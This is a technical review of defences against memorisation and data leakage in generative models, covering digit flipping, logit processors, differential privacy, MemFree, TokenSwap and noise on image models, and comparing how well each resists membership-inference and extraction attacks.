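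The repeated-attempts formula applies here too, with rows in place of queries. CASP, a table of protein measurements that Ward and colleagues used in several tests, has about 36,600 training rows. If each generated row had a 1 in 100,000 chance of copying a particular record, a release a quarter of the size of the training data would have a 9% chance of containing a copy. The chance would be 31% for a release the same size as the training data and 97% for one ten times the size of the training data. A defence that passes a test at one size can fail at a larger one, and an operator who publishes several batches from the same model should test them together.

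The researchers also varied the length of the rows. They simulated columns of ten-digit numbers, trained RealTabFormer on 10,000 rows, and added one column at a time. LevAtt's success rose until the rows reached about 100 digits, then levelled off. The researchers take this as evidence that models memorise long strings more readily. Part of the rise may simply be because each added column gives the attack more characters to compare and makes an accidental match less likely. Either way, tables with account numbers, timestamps or precise measurements carry more risk.

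### The Digit Modifier

The Digit Modifier borrows from techniques for marking databases by flipping bits in the stored values. For each numerical column, it finds the largest absolute value, $\max|x|$. It then gives each number $x$ in the column a flip probability:

$$p(x) = p_{\min} + (p_{\max} - p_{\min})\,\frac{|x|}{\max|x|}$$

The operator chooses $p_{\min}$ and $p_{\max}$, and the method replaces each digit of $x$ independently with probability $p(x)$. If $p_{\min}$ is 0.05, $p_{\max}$ is 0.25 and the largest value in the column is 320, each digit of 301.4 has a 24% chance of changing, and the chance that at least one of the four changes is 66%. Each digit of 3.2 in the same column has only a 5% chance of changing. Ward and colleagues chose this rule to keep small values close to their originals.

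They describe two rules for choosing the replacement digit. In their main algorithm, they draw it at random from the other nine digits, but in their appendix, they add one to the original digit and change 9 to 0. They do not state which rule they used for the reported results.

The flip probability depends on the size of the whole number and ignores the position of the digit. The damage depends mostly on position, as 301.4 shows:

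| Digit changed | Result of adding one | Average shift with a random digit |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds (3) | 401.4 | 300 |
| Tens (0) | 311.4 | 50 |
| Ones (1) | 302.4 | 4.1 |
| Tenths (4) | 301.5 | 0.28 |

Adding one is gentler, except where it meets a 9. Changing the tens digit of 299.4 gives 209.4.

Ward and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 100 digits per row and columns drawn from a normal distribution, N(300, 5). Without protection, LevAtt's AUC was above 0.83. Adding more noise lowered the AUC but sharply increased the Wasserstein distance between the real and synthetic data. The researchers attribute this increase to the narrow range of the data, in which even a little noise produces impossible values. A value of 401.4, for example, lies at least 20 standard deviations above the mean, whether the 5 is the standard deviation or the variance. If one value in ten had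 its hundreds digit raised by one, that change alone would put the column's Wasserstein distance at about 10, at least twice the standard deviation.

The simulated table is close to the worst case for this method. Nearly all its values are within 12% of the largest one, so nearly all receive almost the maximum flip probability and the rule for sparing small values has no effect. The method also distorts the data more than is needed to lower LevAtt's score. LevAtt counts every digit equally, so replacing the tenths digit raises the edit distance as much as replacing the hundreds digit. Changing only the last digits would probably lower the score with a small fraction of the distortion, but it would leave every number almost unchanged, and an attack based on numerical distance would still find the copies.

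### Noise in statistical disclosure control

Statistical offices have altered survey and census records before release for decades to protect people's privacy, a practice known as statistical disclosure control. One standard method adds random noise to each value, scaled to the spread of the column. If the noise has a tenth of the column's standard deviation, the mean stays the same on average, the variance rises by 1%, and independent noise in two columns weakens the correlation between them by about 1%. An office can preserve the correlation by drawing noise that is correlated in the same way as the data.

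Noise of this kind distorts numbers much less than flipping digits does. In a column with a standard deviation of 5, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a Wasserstein distance of about 0.02. It also scrambles the last digits, which tell records apart in such a column. But the record stays close to its original, so anyone who measured the distance would recognise the copy immediately. In a table with 25 such columns, a noisy copy would lie about 2.5 units from its source, while two unrelated records would typically be about 35 units apart.

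Other traditional methods have a similar weakness. *SoK* (2026), a study of attacks that reconstruct personal data from released tables, compares an attack's success on people whose records were in the source data with its success on people whose records were not. The difference was 13 to 20 percentage points for cell suppression, which deletes risky values, and rank swapping, which exchanges values between records. For six differentially private generators, it was between −0.1 and 2.1 points, which is within sampling noise. The traditional methods edit real records, so the original rows remain traceable.

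SMOTE, a common technique for enlarging small datasets, places new rows between a real row and one of its nearest neighbours. In tests by Byun and colleagues, it was the least private method, with a worst-case AUC of 0.83 regardless of how many rows it started from.

Adding noise to synthetic rows has an advantage over adding it to real records only if the synthetic rows are really new. Ward and colleagues suspect that language models sometimes work like perturbation mechanisms themselves, reproducing training rows with small changes. Adding noise to such a row amounts to the old practice of editing a real record.

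### The Tendency-based Logit Processor

At each step of generation, the logit processor does the following:

1. It finds the smallest and largest logits, $u_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$, and rescales all the logits to the range from 0 to 1.
2. It raises each rescaled value to the power $1/t$, where $t$ is the tendency parameter. With $t$ above 1, this pushes values in the middle of the range upwards.
3. It scales the results back to the original range, applies softmax and draws a token.

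In one formula, the new logit is

$$u_i' = u_{\min} + (u_{\max}-u_{\min})\left(\frac{u_i-u_{\min}}{u_{\max}-u_{\min}}\right)^{1/t}$$

The implementation adds a small constant to the denominator, to avoid dividing by zero when all the logits are equal. Here is one step with five possible tokens and $t = 2$, next to an ordinary temperature of 2:

| Logit | Unmodified probability | Rescaled | Square root | New logit | Processor, t = 2 | Temperature 2 |
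|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.880 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 0.736 | 0.717 |
| 10 | 0.119 | 0.833 | 0.913 | 10.95 | 0.259 | 0.264 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 0.333 | 0.577 | 6.93 | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.00004 | 0.167 | 0.408 | 4.90 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 0 | 0.000006 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 | almost 0 | 0.002 |

The processor and temperature scaling treat the leading tokens almost identically. When a token's logit is close to the maximum, the processor divides the gap by roughly $t$, as a temperature of $t$ would. The effect weakens for lower logits, and the lowest logit does not change. This is sensible because tail tokens do a lot of harm at high temperatures.

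If the correct digit of a memorised string had the top row's probability at each of ten steps, the model would reproduce the whole string 28% of the time without protection, 4.7% with the processor and 3.6% at a temperature of 2. At least one of the ten digits would come from the bottom three rows 5% of the time with the processor and 18% at a temperature of 2.

The formula never changes the order of the logits, so it has no effect on greedy decoding. It also has no effect when only two tokens are available, because it leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. RealTabFormer blocks tokens that would not fit the column, and the processor ignores blocked tokens, so a yes-or-no column could get no protection.

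### Results for the logit processor

Ward and colleagues tested the processor on RealTabFormer, using the simulated table and CASP. For each release size, they started with a small $t$ and raised it until LevAtt's AUC fell below 0.55. In a separate series, they raised $t$ until LevAtt's true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 10% fell below 0.125. The AUC fell from as high as 0.79 to about 0.55, and the true-positive rate from as high as 0.48 to below 0.125. The maximum mean discrepancy hardly changed at any release size.

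The results were less favourable for predictive models. Ward and colleagues trained models on real CASP data, unprotected synthetic data and protected synthetic data, then measured their prediction error on held-out real data. Models trained on real data had the smallest error, those trained on unprotected synthetic data a moderately larger one, and those trained on protected synthetic data a larger one still. The gap between protected and unprotected data neither closed nor widened as the tables grew. The researchers call the loss of accuracy reasonable, but that depends on the application, and the loss does not fit easily with their summary that the processor reduces fidelity and utility only slightly.

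An unchanged discrepancy is weak evidence that quality is unchanged. In the paper's comparison of generators, six had an average discrepancy of 0.01, but the AUC of a predictor trained on their output ranged from 0.75 to 0.92, and their average Wasserstein distance ranged from 0.13 to 7.00. The discrepancy is also insensitive to rare but large errors. If 1% of the values in an otherwise perfect column were 1,000 too high, the Wasserstein distance would be 10, but the squared discrepancy would be at most 0.0002.

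Ward and colleagues report the Wasserstein distance for the Digit Modifier but the discrepancy for the logit processor, which makes the two defences hard to compare. A changed hundreds digit raises the first measure sharply, while a few of them barely affect the second. The processor is probably the better method, because when it changes a digit, the model generates the rest of the row to fit, whereas the Digit Modifier could turn a 20-year-old student into a 70-year-old and leave the other columns unchanged. But the reported figures do not measure how large the processor's advantage is.

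They also compared the processor only with unmodified sampling, not with ordinary temperature scaling. In the worked example, a temperature of about 1.85 lowers the top token's probability to 0.736, the same as the processor does. It gives the bottom three tokens 1.4% in total, compared with 0.5% for the processor, but top-k or top-p sampling could remove most of that. The results therefore show that flattening the distribution defeats LevAtt on these two tables, but not that the special curve is needed.

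The benchmark by Byun and colleagues gives the opposite advice, which makes the missing baseline more interesting. For in-context generation, they recommend asking for a few rows at a time, including summary statistics in the prompt and using a low but nonzero temperature. Together these settings lowered the worst-case AUC by up to 14 percentage points and kept over 90% of the original fidelity. Leakage of rare classes fell by up to 39 points. This may be because a low temperature makes the model favour typical rows, so the unusual ones that are easiest to trace appear less often. Ward and colleagues did not try their processor on in-context generators, where they had found the worst leaks, so these experiments don't show whether it would help there.

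### Protection against other attacks

Ward and colleagues raised $t$ until they reached the figure of 0.55. This shows that a suitable $t$ exists for each release, but it is little evidence of how well the processor would work against an attack that wasn't used to choose $t$. They already had three attacks based on numerical distance and density, yet they report only LevAtt for the protected tables.

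*PEG-Tab* (Li, Liu and Khalil, 2026) shows how much a separate attack can matter. The method repairs risky rows while a trained generator is running. It scores each new row by how rare its values are and how close it is to the training data. It then makes two altered versions, favours the lowest-scoring of the three, and withholds the row if the score is still too high. For GReaT, it makes the altered versions by subtracting a penalty from the logits of rare values. The operator needs both the private table and access to the generator.

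Across five tables, four kinds of generator and three seeds, the share of synthetic rows that nearly copied a training row fell from 7.8% to 2.7%, and exact copies fell from 0.5% to zero. Attacks closely related to the method's own score became slightly weaker. But Li and colleagues also tested one membership attack that they never used for scoring or tuning, and its AUC rose by 0.003, which is within the margin of error. Removing near-copies therefore left membership inference about as easy as before, although it was already close to guessing. This attack was run on the other three kinds of generator but not on GReaT, so there is still no such test for a language model.

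A simpler method, generating three times as many rows as needed and discarding the risky ones, did almost as well. It also removed all exact copies, reduced near-copies to 5.1% and produced data that was slightly more useful on average. In a separate test of the stages, altering rows without selection or rejection lowered near-copies only from 7.0% to 6.7%, while the full procedure reached 3.9%. Most of the gain therefore came from combining the alterations with a final check. An operator who already plans to use a logit processor could add such a check with little extra work, if the private table is available for comparison.

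None of these tests included an attacker who knew about the defence and adapted to it, a limitation that Ward and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker could easily adapt to the Digit Modifier with the add-one rule by counting a digit as a match if it equals the original or is one higher. A copied row would then match in every position, whatever the flip probability. An unrelated row of ten random digits would match in full only about once in ten million comparisons, so the attacker would get very few false matches. Using random replacement digits would prevent this attack.

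An attacker could counter the logit processor by looking for copied stretches that survive between changed digits, or by collecting a larger release if the operator publishes one. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Synthetic Data Under Conservative Threat Models*, a UCLA dissertation that includes the LevAtt work, adds two stronger general attacks that need only the released data. One compares likelihoods, and the other combines what several linked tables reveal about the same person. The dissertation finds that attacks on single tables underestimate the leakage in databases of linked tables.

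Neither of Ward and colleagues' defences comes with a formal guarantee, so there is no limit on what a better attack might achieve.

### Private training with DP-2Stage

Differential privacy would provide such a limit, and Afonja and colleagues apply it during fine-tuning in their method, DP-2Stage. They found that DP-SGD works poorly on rows written as text. It adds noise to everything the model learns from the private table, including column names and connecting words such as "is", which are usually not secret. Training therefore uses much of the privacy budget to teach the model the format.

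DP-2Stage first trains GPT-2 on the table format without privacy protection, using either an unrelated public dataset or random values drawn from the ranges of the private columns. It then trains the model on the private table with DP-SGD. The public dataset gives stronger protection, since drawing the random values requires some knowledge of the private data. Predictors trained on the output scored 12–25% higher than with DP-SGD alone.

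In the experiments by Ward and colleagues, LevAtt did no better than guessing against DP-2Stage on every table where training succeeded. They varied the privacy budget on one table, and the protection held at every setting. But a predictor trained on DP-2Stage's output also did no better than guessing, with an average AUC of 0.50, compared with 0.92 for one trained on RealTabFormer's output.

This result reflects the difficulty of training a language model privately more than a general limitation of differential privacy. Li and colleagues also tested MST, which doesn't use a language model. It adds noise to counts taken from the table and generates rows that fit the noisy counts. At ε = 8, MST had a utility score of 0.63, compared with 0.59 for their own method, which has no privacy guarantee. The two methods produced near-copies at about the same rate. At ε = 1, MST's score dropped to 0.31.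 The score averages different measures across tasks, so it only allows a rough comparison. A data holder who has the original table and can accept an ε of about 8 may therefore not need a language model or a logit processor.

That option is less useful for generating rows from a few examples in a prompt. Ward and colleagues argue that differential privacy cannot work there because there is no training stage to protect. This rules out DP-SGD, but not methods that privatise the sampling itself by clipping and averaging logits. Ward and colleagues also point out that the guarantee for fine-tuned models covers only the private training stage. If the same table was in the base model's original training data, the noise added later does not protect those records.

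## Experiments on text: blocking, penalising and replacing tokens

Random noise does more damage in prose than in a column of numbers, because one wrong word can spoil a sentence. In *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B Chat further on news articles so that it memorised some of them, then added random noise to the logits of the 50 most probable tokens at each step. Copying fell only modestly, but the model's score on questions about the articles dropped from 40.5 to 3.3 out of 100.

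Other methods are more selective. MemFree blocks any token that would complete a phrase from the training data. Reversed context-aware decoding penalises the tokens that a protected passage makes more likely. TokenSwap takes the probabilities of common words from a small model that has memorised little.

### Blocking exact matches with MemFree

In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) designed MemFree to find out what an exact-match filter misses. At each step, MemFree checks whether the proposed token and the n − 1 tokens before it form an n-gram (a run of n consecutive tokens) from the training data. If they do, it sets the proposed token's probability to zero and chooses from the rest.

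MemFree checks every token, which avoids two problems with a simpler filter that discards a complete output if it matches the training data. When a model gives a memorised passage a probability close to 1, the simpler filter could discard one output after another and never return anything. It would also accept an output that copied thirty tokens and then diverged from the original.

The tests used the Pile, a public collection of about 800 GB of text. Searching all of it for every token would take too long, so the researchers stored its n-grams in a Bloom filter, a compact structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set. The filter is a long row of bits, all initially zero. To store an n-gram, seven hash functions each convert it into a position in the row, and the software sets the bits at those positions to one. To check an n-gram, the software looks at the same seven positions.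 If any bit is zero, the n-gram was never stored, so the filter never misses a stored n-gram. If all seven are one, the n-gram is probably in the set, but other n-grams may have set those bits. These false positives occurred in about 1% of checks.

For $N$ stored n-grams and a false-alarm rate $f$, the filter needs this many bits:

$$m = \frac{N\,\ln(1/f)}{(\ln 2)^2}$$

A filter with a false-positive rate of 1% needs about 9.6 bits per n-gram, whatever the n-gram's length. The filter for duplicated 10-grams in the Pile took up 1.6 GB, compared with 40.5 GB for all 10-grams. Checking 10,000 n-grams took about 50 milliseconds on one processor core.

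In their experiments, Ippolito and colleagues limited the filter to 10-grams that occurred at least ten times, because models mostly memorise repeated text. A private letter that appeared once would have almost no entries in the filter, so a model that had memorised it could repeat it freely. This gap matters more for privacy than for copyright because popular books, unlike private records, tend to appear online in many copies.

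### Choosing the length of the n-gram

Lowering n prevents shorter copies but also blocks more ordinary phrases. Ippolito and colleagues chose n = 10 after looking at outputs and describe it as cautious. It already blocks some common sayings, such as the sentence about the quick brown fox. But it can miss short secrets, because a six-token phone number can appear in a new sentence without completing any stored 10-gram.

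Wei and colleagues varied n in a test where the prompt included the protected news article, as happens when a chatbot looks up web pages. They measured similarity to the article in eight ways and reported a win rate, which is how often a method's output was less similar than that of another method picked at random. Because the win rate is relative to the other methods tested, it does not measure how much text a method copied and can only be compared within one table.

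| Llama 2 7B Chat, article in the prompt | Win rate | Score on questions about the article |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 24.2% | 53.9 |
| MemFree, n = 24 | 43.0% | 53.9 |
| MemFree, n = 12 | 48.4% | 53.5 |
| MemFree, n = 6 | 63.0% | 47.3 |

The score, out of 100, measures how many words the model's answers share with the correct ones. Reducing n from 12 to 6 raised the win rate more than reducing it from 24 to 12, but it was also the only step that clearly lowered accuracy.

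### Near copies in the GPT-Neo experiment

Ippolito and colleagues tested MemFree on GPT-Neo models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters. They took 30,000 passages from the Pile, gave the models the first 50 tokens of each, and generated the next 50 with greedy decoding. The largest model reproduced more than 12,000 of the passages exactly without MemFree, and four with it. All four appeared fewer than ten times in the Pile, so they were not in the filter.

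The exact copies had often become near copies. With n = 10, the model can copy nine more tokens after each substitution before the next one completes a stored 10-gram. Five substitutions are therefore enough to get a 50-token passage past the filter with 45 tokens intact. Most outputs in the experiment needed fewer than five changes. These are some of the substitutions:

| Token in the original | What the model wrote |
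|---|---|
| Wildlife | Wildife |
| claim | claims |
| Quarter | quarter |
| reckoned | reckon |
| sections | categories |

In another output, the model wrote "mailto://" instead of "mailto:", and the altered link still contained an email address.

Substitutions like these are common because the next most probable token is often another form of the same word. The memorised text before the substitution stays in the context, so the model can easily return to the passage at the following token. With MemFree, the average BLEU score between the output and the original stayed near 0.6 at every model size. Long lists of numbers were reproduced almost unchanged, one with a score of 0.95. In 0.16% of cases, the output was noticeably closer to the original with MemFree than without it.

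Outputs can therefore leak memorised training data without overlapping with it verbatim. Even for unprotected models, Ippolito and colleagues found up to twice as much memorisation when they also counted outputs with a BLEU score above 0.75. They warn that this threshold can overestimate or underestimate memorisation.

A user can also obtain near copies by changing the format of the prompt. The researchers gave GPT-3 the first 100 words of 42 open-source licences. One version of the model closely reproduced 30 of the licences when the prompt kept its original format, 25 when it had double spaces, 25 when it was in lower case and 13 when it was in capitals. GPT-3 had no MemFree filter, but its outputs followed the format of the prompt, so a filter that compared exact characters would have missed many of them. An operator could convert all text to one case and spacing before checking it. This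 would not catch synonyms or translated variable names, and translating variable names was enough to get memorised code past GitHub Copilot's filter.

### What blocking costs

MemFree sometimes blocks text that doesn't need protection. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 40% of entirely original 50-token passages would trigger the filter at least once. Replacing a word with a synonym usually does no harm, but replacing any part of a number makes it wrong. In examples from Wei and colleagues, the 2008 hurricane season became the "200" season, and a correct total of $12,000 became "$12,00".

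Ippolito and colleagues estimated the worst case by checking the reference answers of standard benchmarks against their filter. In most English tasks, between 1% and 5% of the 10-grams in the answers triggered it, and many of these were false alarms. But because long answers contain many 10-grams, 89% of the reference summaries of US bills included at least one blocked phrase, often the name of a law. In a Russian task, the filter blocked 43% of the 10-grams. GPT-Neo's vocabulary was built for English and splits Russian words into many small tokens, so ten tokens may cover only a few ordinary words. These figures apply to a model that must match the reference answer word for word, and a model free to rephrase would lose less.

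An operator can reduce unnecessary blocking by raising n, lowering the filter's false-alarm rate or leaving out sources that are acceptable to quote, such as Wikipedia and legal documents. Raising n also allows longer copies, and lowering the false-alarm rate requires a larger filter.

### Penalising a protected passage

Reversed context-aware decoding, which Wei and colleagues tested alongside MemFree, adapts a method for making answers more faithful to a supplied document. The original method strengthens the document's influence on each token, and the reversed one weakens it. The operator keeps a store of protected passages. For each prompt, the software retrieves the most similar passage and then runs the model twice at every step, once with the prompt and once with the passage. It combines the two sets of logits:

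$$p(y_i) = \mathrm{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,u(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) - \alpha\,u(y_i \mid c, y_{<i})\big]$$

Here $u$ is the logit, $x$ is the prompt, $c$ is the retrieved passage, $y_{<i}$ is the output so far and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose there are two possible next tokens. With the prompt alone, the token from the protected passage has a logit of 5 and the other has a logit of 4, so the protected token has a probability of 73%. With the passage as context, the logits are 8 and 3. At $\alpha = 1$, the new logits are 2 × 5 − 8 = 2 and 2 × 4 − 3 = 5. The protected token's probability falls to 4.7%.

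The penalty depends on how much the passage changes the logits. If the protected token's logit leads by 5 both with and without the passage, it still leads by 5 after the correction. A model that has memorised a passage almost perfectly may assign the next word just as high a probability without the passage in its context, so the method may be weakest on the text that the model has memorised best.

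Wei and colleagues compared the methods on the model they had trained on news articles, this time without the articles in the prompt:

| Method | Win rate | Score on questions about protected articles | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.6% | 40.5 | 1.00 |
| MemFree, n = 6 | 24.8% | 36.2 | 0.94 |
| Noise on the logits | 28.9% | 3.3 | 0.99 |
| Reversed context-aware decoding, α = 3 | 41.7% | 40.5 | 0.53 |
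| Instruction not to reproduce copyrighted text | 54.1% | 33.4 | 1.00 |

The simple instruction had the highest win rate in this table, but it is unreliable. In one test with the article in the prompt, the model copied the same 154 consecutive words with and without the instruction.

Reversed context-aware decoding was mostly inactive when the researchers measured accuracy, which is why it seems not to reduce accuracy. The software applies the penalty only when the prompt is close enough to a stored passage, and a short question usually is not. When the researchers ensured that the right article was always retrieved, the score fell to 14.9 at α = 1 and 5.7 at α = 3, because subtracting a news article's influence removes its facts as well as its wording.

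The method also needs a copy of everything it protects. This is practical for a publisher's articles, but a hospital would have to keep its patient records next to the model and search them for every prompt. MemFree has a milder form of the same problem, since anyone who obtained its Bloom filter could test whether a given phrase was in the training data.

### Replacing common words with TokenSwap

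TokenSwap, described by Prashant, Ponkshe and Salimi (2025) in *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLMs*, needs neither the training data nor a list of protected passages. It is based on the observation that small models memorise much less than large ones but can still write grammatical sentences. The method runs a large model and a small one side by side and uses the small one only to choose among common words.

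Let $G$ be the set of common words. The new probability of a token $v$ is

$$p_{\text{final}}(v) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{main}}(v) & \text{if } v \notin G \\[4pt] \dfrac{\sum_{w \in G} p_{\text{main}}(w)}{\sum_{w \in G} p_{\text{small}}(w)}\; p_{\text{small}}(v) & \text{if } v \in G \end{cases}$$

The fraction keeps the total probability of the common words the same as in the large model. In this example, $G$ has three words and "the" comes next in the memorised passage:

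| Next word | Large model | Small model | TokenSwap |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 90% | 20% | 47.5% |
| a | 3% | 15% | 35.6% |
| his | 2% | 5% | 11.9% |
| old (not in G) | 5% | 1% | 5% |

The small model assigns the other 59% to words that appear in neither $G$ nor the table. Greedy decoding would still choose "the" here. It departs from the passage only where the small model assigns a higher probability to a different common word.

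To build $G$, Prashant and colleagues started with the 500 most frequent words in a large collection of American English and kept 110 that mainly serve grammar, such as articles, prepositions, pronouns and auxiliary verbs. These made up 23.3% of the tokens in a sample of web text. The list contains no digits, because a small model's choice of digits could ruin a calculation. TokenSwap therefore gives a memorised phone number or account number no direct protection. It can only disrupt the words leading up to the number.

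The method assumes that the small model has not also memorised the passage. The researchers used DistilGPT-2 and say that models with fewer than 100 million parameters memorise a negligible amount. This may not hold for heavily duplicated text, which a GPT-Neo model with only 125 million parameters often reproduced in experiments by Borec and colleagues.

### The theoretical claim

Prashant and colleagues also give a bound on how often a memorised passage survives. Take a passage of $l$ tokens that the large model reproduces under greedy decoding. They show that the probability $q$ that TokenSwap also reproduces it under greedy decoding satisfies

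$$q \le e^{-\gamma(1-\beta)\,l}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the share of common words in typical text, and $\beta$ is the most probable common word's share of the total probability of all common words, averaged over positions. If the small model has not memorised the passage, it produces the right common word with probability at most $\beta$ on average. The copy therefore continues at each position with probability at most $1 - \gamma(1-\beta)$, and multiplying over $l$ positions gives the exponential.

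The result depends heavily on $\beta$. With the measured $\gamma$ of 0.233 and a $\beta$ of 0.7, at most 3% of 50-token passages and about 0.01% of 128-token passages would survive. With a $\beta$ of 0.9, the limits are 31% and 5%.

This guarantee is much weaker than differential privacy. It bounds the average probability over passages drawn at random from typical text, so a particular passage whose common words are all easy to predict will still appear in full every time. The proof also assumes that positions are independent, but a small model that correctly predicts one word of a stock phrase will probably predict the next one too.

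The bound does not cover random sampling either. Suppose TokenSwap gives a probability of 0.5 to each of the 12 common words in a 50-token passage, and the other 38 tokens have a probability of 0.99 each. The chance of an exact copy is about 0.017% per attempt, compared with 61% without TokenSwap, if all 50 tokens had a probability of 0.99. An attacker who made 10,000 attempts would still have an 81% chance of getting the passage at least once.

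### Results for TokenSwap

All of the paper's copying tests use greedy decoding. Besides exact matches, Prashant and colleagues report ROUGE-L. This score is the length of the longest sequence that the output and the original share in order, allowing gaps, divided by the length of the original. Changing a few spellings would barely lower it, so reporting it addresses the main criticism of MemFree.

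| Model and text | Copying measure | Without TokenSwap | With TokenSwap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, stories | Exact matches | 83.35% | 0.10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematical text | Exact matches | 93.55% | 1.80% |
| Pythia 6.9B, passages from the Pile | Exact matches | 65.22% | 5.98% |
| Llama 3 8B, programming problems | ROUGE-L above 0.8 | 9.65% | 0.96% |

The first two rows come from an artificial stress test, in which the researchers trained the model 50 times on the same 2,000 texts. The last two come from tests on models as their developers released them, and are better evidence of what an operator could expect. The Pythia test covered 184 passages that earlier work had identified as memorised, and the number of exact copies fell from 120 to 11. Average ROUGE-L on these passages fell from 0.80 to 0.38, so TokenSwap broke up most near copies as well. It intervenes at roughly every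 fourth token, and a different preposition or pronoun often changes how the sentence continues. Some copying remained; in one of the paper's examples, the story kept several lines of the original dialogue before it diverged.

TokenSwap made the released models slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text. The average loss per token rose from 2.80 to 2.88 for Pythia and from 2.38 to 2.52 for Llama 3 8B, increasing perplexity by about 8% and 15%. But in the stress test the loss on new text fell, probably because the small model's probabilities offset some of the damage from training 50 times on the same texts.

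TokenSwap changed Llama 3 8B's accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks by at most 0.8 percentage points, or one question out of the 128 in each test. These benchmarks need only a short answer, so they are a poor test of a method that changes the small words in long passages. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) later tested longer outputs and found that, when copying was low, TokenSwap generally kept more fluency and factual accuracy than MemFree or reversed context-aware decoding.

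TokenSwap also compared well with Goldfish, a defence applied during training. Goldfish leaves a fraction of the tokens out of the training objective, so the model never learns to predict them from the preceding text. For the test, models were trained 50 times on each of 2,000 Wikipedia passages. The unprotected model reproduced 7.8% of the passages exactly. TokenSwap reduced this to 0.1%, and Goldfish reduced it to zero when it left out a third or a quarter of the tokens. The loss on other text was 3.435 without protection, 3.443 with TokenSwap and about 3.5 with either version of Goldfish.

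Prashant and colleagues say that TokenSwap does not address membership inference or advanced attacks, and that code may need a different word list. The word list is also specific to English.

### Copying that shares few words

A text can follow its source closely and still share hardly any phrases with it. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a model continued a news report about deaths in childbirth in Peru. MemFree cut the longest run of shared words from 139 to 4, but a measure of similarity in meaning fell only from 0.98 to 0.90. None of the methods they tested prevented outputs with very similar meaning.

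Chen, Asai and colleagues (*CopyBench*, 2024) tested this on novels. To measure literal copying, they gave models 200 words from one of 16 copyrighted books and compared the output with the book's next 50 words, counting it as a copy if ROUGE-L was above 0.8. To measure non-literal copying, they gave models the beginning of a scene based on one of 118 novels and asked for an original story. They counted a story as copying the plot if it contained more than five events from a list of about 20, and as copying characters if it used more than three names that were not in the prompt.

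| Model | Literal copying | Plot copying | Character copying | Recall of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% | 40.0 |
| Llama 3 70B with MemFree | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% | 40.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.4% | 4.0% | 10.3% | 30.1 |
| Llama 2 70B with MemFree | 0.3% | 3.8% | 10.9% | 30.1 |

MemFree removed most literal copying but did not change how often models reused characters or plot events. Llama 3 8B, a smaller model tested without any defence, also copied text literally less often than it reused characters (0.2% of cases compared with 4.5%). The plot figures are less certain than the others because a language model identified the events in each story. People who checked a sample agreed with about two thirds of the events it had found.

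The TokenSwap paper reports no comparable result and measures only overlap in words and text characters. TokenSwap leaves names, nouns and most verbs to the large model, so there is little reason to expect it to prevent copying of fictional characters or plot. Neither benchmark measures imitation of an author's style.

How much this matters depends on what the operator wants to protect. US copyright law covers plots and characters to some extent, and a court explained in 1930 that otherwise "a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations". Copyright does not cover facts, so both benchmarks treat a correct answer about a protected text as a sign of quality. But a correct answer that revealed a patient's diagnosis or a customer's address would be a leak, however the model phrased it.

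## Experiments on image generators

Small random errors do less harm to a picture than to a sentence or a table of numbers, so output noise is a natural defence to try on images. Autoregressive image models generate tokens as language models do, so an operator can add noise to their logits. Diffusion models have no token logits, so defences for them change the process that turns random noise into a picture.

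### Noise on autoregressive image models

An autoregressive image model uses an encoder to compress a picture into a grid of tokens. The model predicts the tokens, and a decoder turns them back into pixels. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025), Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues attacked three families of these models, all trained on ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. VAR and RAR choose tokens from a fixed list and so produce logits. MAR's tokens are continuous. Each is a list of decimal numbers generated by a small diffusion model inside MAR.

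Their membership attack compares the model's predictions for an image with and without its class label, because the label tends to change the predictions more for training images. For extraction, they gave a model the first few tokens of a training image (30 for VAR and RAR, 5 for MAR) and let it generate the rest. They counted the result as a copy if its SSCD score against the original was at least 0.75. SSCD turns each image into a vector using a network trained to recognise copied images. The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones.

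They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). An image-recognition network extracts features from real and generated pictures, and FID compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the two sets:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Lower is better. Without any defence, the largest model of each family gave these results:

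| Model | Output | Members found at 1% false positives | Training images extracted | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR-d30 | Logits | 94.6% | 698 | 1.92 |
| RAR-XXL | Logits | 49.8% | 36 | 1.48 |
| MAR-H | Continuous tokens | 3.4% | 5 | 1.55 |

The 698 copies took only 5,000 attempts, but the attacker needed part of each image to begin with.

Kowalczuk and colleagues tested a defence that adds normally distributed noise to the logits of VAR and RAR, and to MAR's tokens after sampling. Among the models with logits, the defence produced the largest relative drop in membership inference on RAR-XL, where the share of training images identified fell from 26% to 4.4%. They also tested dataset inference, which pools the scores of many images to decide whether a whole collection was in the training data. For the smallest VAR and RAR models, the number of images this attack needed rose from 80 to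 3,000 in one case and from 200 to 8,000 in the other. However, noise this strong severely damaged the pictures, and the researchers judge the defence insufficient for both families.

Extraction was harder to stop. At σ = 1.0, the noise protected only 93 of VAR-d30's 698 extracted images without much loss of quality. One likely reason is that, even without noise, none of the extracted images matched its original token for token. They became near-identical only after decoding, so changing a few more tokens does not necessarily prevent a close copy.

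Noise added to logits also averages out. An attack that averages the scores of 256 tokens reduces independent noise by a factor of 16 but preserves the small advantage that a training image has at each token.

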